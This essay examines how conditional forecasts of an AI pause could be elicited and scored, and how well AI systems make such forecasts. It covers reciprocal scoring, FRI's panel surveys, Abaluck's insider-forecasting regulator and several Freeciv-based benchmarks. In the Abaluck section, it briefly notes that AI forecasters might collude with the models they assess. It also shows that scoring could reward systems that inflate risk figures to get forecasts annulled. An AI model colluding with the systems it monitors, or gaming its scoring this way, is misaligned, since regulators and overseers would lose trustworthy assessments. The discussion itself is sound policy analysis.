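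Private information is another weakness of reciprocal scoring, and the paper proposes large teams to address it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But searching is less likely to uncover an AI company's secrets than an obscure article. In mid-October 2026, an OpenAI employee who knew that training had resumed would have earned more under reciprocal scoring by predicting what outsiders believed. The paper also warns of lazy answers and collusion between teams, and suggests visible team discussions, prizes for good explanations and anonymity.

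The main test of reciprocal scoring used short-term questions whose answers could soon be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly offered them prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or prizes drawn by lottery. In the main comparison, the accuracy and reciprocal scoring groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

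This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes on the same questions, so the people predicting their answers were predicting forecasts that would be checked against real outcomes within weeks. Neither team's forecasts about the effect of an AI pause would be checked that way.

The method also assumes that forecasters broadly agree about who is well informed. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the worried side finished with a median of 20% and the skeptical side with 0.12%. If FRI had paid each side to match the other's median, a worried participant's best answer would have been 0.12%. Mixing the 22 people at random into two teams of 11 would not have helped much, because each team's median would probably have come from whichever side had more members on that team.

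The main advantage of reciprocal scoring for policy questions is that it can reward an interventional forecast. In the paper's second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths, first with no special assumption and then assuming that each of 11 policies and two combinations took effect *immediately*. Forecasters didn't have to consider what crisis might have led a government to require masks. The same wording for AI would be "suppose this law takes effect tomorrow". Forecasters would then estimate the effect of a pause in today's world, which may differ from its effect after a disaster. The forecast without the assumption also includes some chance that the policy takes effect later, so the difference between the two forecasts may understate the policy's effect.

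In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, so that people get feedback within days on forecasts for 2050 or 2100. They call this a "silver-standard" measure and think it deserves trust only where it reduces random variation or bias, or helps to predict results that can be checked. For AI, that means testing it first on questions about the next few years.

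### Settlement by a future panel

A panel that votes years later has an advantage over reciprocal scoring because its members will have seen what happened. FRI uses this method in its LEAP surveys. In 2025 it asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the best match for what had happened. FRI then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

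Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the answers were predicted shares of the panel, not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

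An invented example shows how misleading the original description could be. One expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of panellists to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so that expert expects an average share of 24%. Another gives rapid progress a 5% chance but thinks the panel is easily impressed, and expects shares of 90% and 20%. This expert also expects an average share of about 24%.

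One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that settling the question by the panel's views allowed FRI to reward accuracy. The author defended calling the results probabilities, but agreed that FRI should have said "best matching". Bouchard had also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress. The author answered that some panellists thought it had already happened.

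The blogger titotal also raised the issue, and by 2 December 2025 FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard welcomed the change. The new wording is accurate, but it is less informative about AI than the old wording appeared to be.

The AGI question in the 2026 survey has a better form because FRI asked for the *probability* that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, though this is the probability of a vote result. Under a pause, forecasters would also have to consider how much the panel would be allowed to see.

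A future panel could help settle the effect of a pause. If a pause began in 2028, a panel in 2036 could estimate how many years the pause had delayed AGI, and forecasters today could predict that estimate. The panel would have eight years of evidence that today's forecasters lack, though it still wouldn't know what would have happened without the pause. If no pause came, the organizer would annul the question.

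### A forecast that triggers a pause

Forecasts could also be used to trigger a pause, as the economist Jason Abaluck proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). An outside agency would run a set of AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the probability of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would lead to a pause on further frontier development and a human audit.

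Abaluck argues that most existing proposals would take effect only after a model shows a dangerous ability, which may be too late. He wants forecasts to be as specific as contracts on a betting exchange and lists five components.

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
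| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary or substantial factor |

This is far more precise than "if an AI pause occurs", but the list omits who decides. The last component especially needs a judge, because if an attacker had used three companies' models and a textbook, people could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-7 was a substantial factor.

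The regulator would also need to combine several risks into one figure, and Abaluck suggests it might use the largest. Three independent disasters with a 4% chance each would then count as a 4% risk, although the chance of at least one is 11.5%. He leaves the threshold for a pause to later work, but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

The pause would end when the forecast probability of disaster *if development resumed* had stayed low for a fixed period. This clear rule for ending the pause is an advantage over Sanders and Casar's bill, under which a pause would last until a department hired its staff. But the rule depends only on the risk after resuming, and it should also account for the risk of staying paused. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the risk is 6% if development resumes. Suppose also that the risk is 5.5% if the pause continues, because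 a dangerous model is already on the internet. The pause would then go on indefinitely, though it lowers the risk by only half a percentage point.

Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of how the risk would change under different regulations would be more relevant, but says they would depend heavily on the details of each regulation. His conditional forecasts show that some action is needed, but "they do not reveal the right action". A regulator can't tell from a 6% risk from GPT-7 without safeguards whether to require customer checks, require training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or stop its release. FRI's biosecurity study came closer to answering that question because it asked for the risk with two safeguards in place.

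The rule for ending the pause could also end it too early. If development can resume only after reassuring evidence appears, then a future in which it resumes is probably safe. A forecaster asked for the risk "if development resumes" could therefore correctly give a low number today, before any such evidence exists, and the rule would then lift the pause. Asking for the risk "if development resumes tomorrow, whatever the forecasts show" would avoid this.

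### High forecasts that nobody can test

A regulator that blocks the deployments with the highest forecast risk can't find out whether those forecasts were right. Suppose forecasting systems give 20 models a 10% chance each of causing a disaster and 80 models a 1% chance each, and the regulator blocks the 20 because they exceed a 5% threshold. If the true risk of those 20 was also 1%, nobody will learn that from the record, and society will have lost their benefits for little gain in safety. If the other 80 were more dangerous than forecast, disasters would eventually reveal it. Regulators would therefore see only the mistakes that were too optimistic, and would tend to push later forecasts upward.

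Ordinary scoring makes this worse. Brier scoring rewards honesty in a conditional forecast only if the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition is met, and here it does. A forecaster that honestly gives 1% lets the deployment go ahead and faces an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. If it reports 6%, the regulator blocks the deployment, which annuls the forecast and makes the penalty zero. A regulator that chose forecasting systems by their scores would favour those whose forecasts always triggered a pause.

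Abaluck's partial answer is to test the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models and security incidents short of a disaster. Many of these can be settled whether or not the regulator blocks a deployment. Success would show that inside information helps and that the probabilities are reliable for common events, but it would be weaker evidence that a forecast of a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths is reliable.

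Reciprocal scoring would remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the payment wouldn't depend on deployment. But it rewards agreement, and Abaluck already worries that AI forecasters might collude with the models they assess. AI forecasters built from similar models might also agree because they make the same mistakes. It would be safer to have them predict the forecasts of a panel of human superforecasters who had seen the same confidential material.

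The human audit could test the systems more directly if each one forecast the auditors' findings before the audit began, such as whether GPT-7 helps novices complete a particular laboratory task. The regulator could score those forecasts within weeks, even if GPT-7 were never released to the public. This would test how well the systems predict a dangerous ability, but not how well they predict whether that ability would lead to a disaster.

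## AI systems as conditional forecasters

Abaluck's proposal assumes that AI systems can make good conditional forecasts. Their forecasts are at least cheap. Unlike a conditional market, an AI forecaster needs no stakes or refunds, so a branch with a 1.5% chance costs no more to forecast than one with a 50% chance. FutureSearch's 54 grant forecasts, described earlier, cost about a dollar each, whereas Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

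*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's regular test of AI forecasting. Half of the 1,000 questions for AI models were about pairs of events, such as a stock-market high and a recession. The models had to give the probability of all four combinations of the two events happening or not, which is enough to calculate a conditional forecast. Some pairs covered eight dates and so needed 32 forecasts. The human forecasters received 200 ordinary questions and no pairs, because experts are expensive.

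### Thirty-three questions about one government order

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its model Fable, and Americans lost access too. That month a forecaster at FutureSearch used cheap AI forecasts to model the dispute, wanting to know when Americans would regain access.

The model started from four possible reasons for the order: political leverage over Anthropic, an honest mistake, fear of what Fable could do, and fear of foreigners using it. FutureSearch's AI system estimated how likely each reason was, then forecast what the government and Anthropic would do if it were the true one. For example, it forecast whether Anthropic would check customers' identities so that it could serve US citizens again. Other questions covered outcomes, including the date of Fable's return. The project took two days and had 33 questions that the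 forecaster considered critical, too many for a human crowd to answer carefully before the news made them outdated.

Political leverage was the most likely of the four reasons, but its probability was below 50%, and each of the others was above 10%. The forecaster's median date for Fable's return to Americans was initially 12 July. On 20 June, after new statements from President Trump, the forecaster moved it to 7 July. Polymarket traders were more optimistic and generally put the chance of a return by 1 July above 50%.

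The result depended heavily on how likely each of the four reasons was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their chances were 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, in the order above, and that the corresponding chances of a return by mid-July were 60%, 80%, 20% and 40%. The overall chance of a return would be 54%. Proof of an honest mistake would raise it to 80%, and proof that officials feared Fable's abilities would lower it to 20%. FutureSearch now uses the case in its documentation to argue that an unconditional forecast can hide the most useful information.

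The common-cause problem matters less here than for a pause, because the reason for the order was already fixed, though unknown, and nobody was deciding whether to bring it about. If the order was about leverage, the forecaster wanted to account for everything else this would reveal about the government. The forecaster recommended using AI for conditional forecasts only when the condition concerns the present or a decision the user can make immediately, which rules out a national pause.

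As far as the forecaster knew, nobody had measured the accuracy of conditional forecasts, whether by people or AI. A superforecaster who read these forecasts thought they looked very good, but that opinion doesn't measure their accuracy. Dozens of forecasts by separate AI agents were bound to contradict each other, so the forecaster reconciled them by hand, with Anthropic's Claude pointing out inconsistencies. Using one AI system to correct another could compound the errors. The model also grouped many possible deals into a single outcome called "compromise" to limit the number of questions.

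### Skill on ordinary questions and conditional ones

AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. They projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans, with general models about six months behind.

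Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this. It objects in *Not So Fast* that FRI compares improving AI systems with people who answered a single round of questions in 2024. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that superforecasters remain almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions taken from forecasting platforms. The objection about the baseline is fair. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that their top model and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they had to compare the two through other models.

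Part of the AI systems' success on platform questions came from copying market forecasts. When FRI included the current market forecast in the prompt, the leading model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Conditional questions about AI policy rarely have a market forecast to copy, since hardly anyone trades on them.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional questions. According to Alexander's post, FRI tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they hadn't entirely understood the concept. The post gives no figures, and FRI doesn't seem to have published the test, so its design and the size of the gap are unknown. The question pairs in the original ForecastBench are the closest published design, but the October 2025 update describes only single yes-or-no questions.

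The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasting. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. FRI expected better measurements within a few months.

### Whether the answers fit together

Conditional forecasts can be tested for consistency without waiting for any event. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of related questions and checked the answers against ten rules of probability. These included the rule that P(A) × P(B|A) must equal P(A and B), and the averaging rule for a conditional pair.

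The researchers measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. A model that gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and the only other party 60% narrowly fails their test. On some rules, including those for conditional probabilities, models with fewer violations were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9. But when the researchers corrected a model's answers to satisfy one rule, it didn't get better at following the others or at forecasting.

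Newer models still break the rules. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's movements in share prices. In one bad case, the model gave these answers:

| Event | Stated chance |
|---|---|
| The share falls by less than its usual daily movement | 40.00% |
| It rises by less than its usual daily movement | 38.33% |
| Either of these happens | 81.67% |

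The first two add up to 78.33%, so the third is too high. A bettor could buy a third of a $1 ticket on each of the first two events for 26.1 cents in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the last for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel, which leaves a profit of 1.1 cents whatever happens to the share.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Questions that linked two companies made even the most coherent model more inconsistent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold. Conditional forecasts are likely to have both problems, because every question links two events and the condition adds detail that may not matter.

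FutureSearch forecasts both branches of a pair together, with one written explanation, to keep them coherent. This should reduce accidental differences between them. But any two probabilities can form a coherent pair, and even a coherent set of forecasts can be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every share would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

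### Playing one game twice

Researchers can run a computer game with and without a given event, which a policymaker can't do with an AI pause in 2028. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, do research and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60, gave AI models a report on the state of its world, and asked about later turns, up to turn 270, such as whether a certain civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

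Their design separates three kinds of forecast. Let Y be the outcome and X a change of government to a republic.

- *P(Y)* is the chance of the outcome as the game stands. To settle the question, researchers continue the game.
- *P(Y|X)* is the chance of the outcome in games where the civilization becomes a republic by itself. To estimate it, researchers need a large collection of games.
- *P(Y|do(X))* is the chance of the outcome if someone makes the civilization a republic. To settle the question, researchers copy the saved game, change the government and play on.

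The last two can differ because a civilization has to discover a technology before it can become a republic. Civilizations that become republics on their own may be better at research, which would also help them in other ways. The published version doesn't yet include forecasts of P(Y|X), so it can't show whether AI systems confuse the two.

Lee and colleagues intervened by either changing a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They compared two forecasts for the same question, one made without mentioning the change and one made after describing it, and checked both against what happened in the changed game. The "gain" is how much closer the second forecast came. Suppose a model forecasts 40% at first and 50% after learning of the change, and the event then happens in the changed game. If the gain is the fall in the Brier score, it is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11.

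All nine models in the comparison had positive average gains, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so they made some use of the information. But a gain doesn't show that a model estimated the effect of the change correctly. If the event in the example would have happened in the original game too, the change had no effect on it, but the model would still have gained 0.11 for predicting an effect.

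In their placebo test, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, to see whether the word "if" alone would disturb its forecasts. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.165, almost the same as its 0.169 without a condition. With the real condition, a change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. The test shows that Opus 4.5 responded to the content of the condition, but not that it responded accurately.

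The nine models did not include Opus 4.5, so this result does not necessarily contradict the positive gains. The changed game may also have been harder to predict, which would raise the score even if the condition helped. Lee and colleagues call the conditional part of their work a demonstration, too small to be a proper benchmark of interventions. The models weren't very good at the ordinary questions either, with average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313. There is also no useful human comparison, because the ten people in a pilot study did no better on average than someone who gave every possible answer equal probability.

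### Right direction, wrong size

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same game, reached a less encouraging result. It used 475 game worlds and 11 kinds of change, including gifts of money, extra cities and altered attitudes between civilizations. From each saved game, the researchers played an unchanged version, one with the real change and one with a trivial change as a placebo. They then asked 11 models how much each change would shift quantities such as a civilization's wealth or number of cities.

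Their main score for the size of an effect is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the true effects)

Suppose a change adds four cities. A model that predicts four scores 1, and one that predicts no effect scores 0. A model that predicts ten is wrong by six and scores 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, although it got the direction right.

All 11 models scored below zero in the main setting, which means they would have done better by answering that nothing would change. The table shows four of them. For ordinary forecasts, zero is the score for extending the current trend, and for direction it is the score of a simple baseline.

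| | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect | Real change against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

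The placebo scores in the last column explain much of the failure. A score of 1 means that the placebo didn't move the forecasts at all, and 0 means that it moved them as much as the real change did. Trivial changes moved Opus 5's forecasts 88% as far as real ones did. The models appear to treat any change they are told about as important. Chance events in the game limit how well anyone can predict an effect, so the ceiling is only 0.39, but they can't account for scores below zero.

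Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting the effects of interventions. Of the 11 models, GLM-5.3 ranked first at forecasting quantities, second at predicting the size of an effect, and eighth at predicting its direction.

These results are compatible with the positive gains in Lee and colleagues' study, which used other models and only two kinds of change. A yes-or-no question can also reward an exaggerated forecast, which Li and colleagues' measure penalizes. If a change causes an event, a model that raises its forecast from 40% to 95% gains more on a yes-or-no question than one that moves to a more sensible 60%.

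Anyone who asks an AI system how a pause would affect the chance of an AI disaster could add a placebo question to the real pair, asking for the chance of the same disaster if Congress merely renames a federal AI office. If the renaming shifts the forecast by four percentage points and the pause shifts it by five, the five-point shift deserves little weight.

Freeciv is much simpler than politics, and its civilizations follow fixed rules. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may not matter much for comparing types of question, since the drop in skill from ordinary to causal forecasts could be similar in the game and the real world. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the table gives a reason to doubt it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, and nobody has such a manual for Congress.

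### Forecasting a thousand branches

One could ask an AI system directly for an interventional forecast, as FutureSearch does for decisions. Alexander reports that the experts he spoke to weren't excited about prompting for one. They pointed out that one can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by treating each background factor as a further condition. He thinks conditioning on ten factors would be an enormous amount of work for people but would cost only somewhat more with an AI system.

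This is the "controls" method from the discussion of a pause and an AI disaster. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs a pair of forecasts and an estimate of how likely it is, which makes 3,072 answers. At a dollar per answer, that costs about $3,000. Twenty factors would cost over $3 million, so the number of factors is limited even when forecasts are cheap.

Controls have another problem besides cost. Adding more branches won't correct for a factor missing from the list, such as secret evidence that AI is dangerous. The AI system might even infer the missing factor. When asked to imagine a pause with no shock, no public pressure and a president opposed to it, a sensible forecaster will wonder why the pause passed, and may conclude that legislators have such evidence.

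Averaging over many branches reduces random errors but not shared ones. If an AI system estimates the effect of a pause at twice its true size in every branch, the weighted average will also be twice the true effect. The reaction to placebos in Li and colleagues' study suggests that such errors are common.

Real-world outcomes also can't settle the forecasts. Only one of the 1,024 combinations will occur, with or without a pause, so 2,047 of the 2,048 branch forecasts will be annulled. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *forecasting the way i think about it* raises the related objection that people who "hold all else equal" to isolate a policy's effect are hardly forecasting any more, because a world in which only the policy changes will never occur.

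At least one company already tries something like the many-branches method, according to Alexander, but there are no studies of how well it works. Researchers could test it directly in Freeciv by listing ten factors in a saved game, combining the branch forecasts, and comparing the result with what happens when they make the change in the game themselves.

For real policies, the best available substitute is past cases whose effects researchers have estimated. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that AI models judged the effects of such policies correctly 79.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69.3% on cases where the direction of the effect was in real doubt. It was 38% for laws that let people carry guns and 39% for fines on parents who collect their children late from daycare, which are known for increasing late pickups. Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly when the correct answer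 was also the intuitive one. A pause in AI development could easily have counterintuitive effects, such as moving development to less careful countries.

*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test that uses numerical data on five policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. A statistical model fitted to earlier activity estimates what would have happened without each change. AI models and 12 people familiar with the system then answer 40 questions about whether activity rose, fell or stayed within 20% of that estimate. This comes closer to scoring a policy forecast, but the answers treated as correct are themselves estimates, and the 40 questions are far from independent because they cover only five events. The method also needs frequent data from before and after the policy. A first national pause on AI training has no such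 data, and its most important possible outcome, a disaster, is rare.

### When the subject is AI itself

Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Some experts don't expect the underestimation to continue. They see the misses as one large error rather than many, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little works badly for forecasting AI progress.

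An error of this kind would carry over into every branch. In the earlier invented example, AI is equally likely to progress fast or slowly, and a pause lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 from 50% to 30%. Suppose a forecaster knows the correct chance of AGI under fast and slow progress, with or without a pause, but gives fast progress only a 20% chance. She would then forecast a 32% chance of AGI without a pause and 18% with one. She would underestimate both the chance of AGI and the effect of the pause, which she would put at 14 percentage points instead of 20.

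Adding the speed of AI progress as a condition would avoid this particular mistake, provided the AI system can reason properly about a world with fast progress. The FRI experts were doubtful about a similar shortcut. They said that an AI forecaster told to pretend it expects rapid progress gives higher numbers for everything related to AI without working out the implications.

More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as epidemics, house prices in a bubble and hyperinflation. In the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models forecast better 30 turns ahead but worse 210 turns ahead, because they extended the growth too confidently and set the top of their range too high. When forecasting prices in Brazil from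 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

Computing power and AI companies' revenue have also grown very fast, and a pause or a war over Taiwan could interrupt that growth. A forecast for the branch with no pause still has to allow for a war. An AI system could therefore be too cautious about new AI abilities and too confident that spending on AI will keep growing, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Yes-or-no questions would probably hide the second error. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, the more capable models looked better when asked whether a quantity would pass a threshold, and worse when they had to forecast the whole range of possible values. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring both types of forecast.
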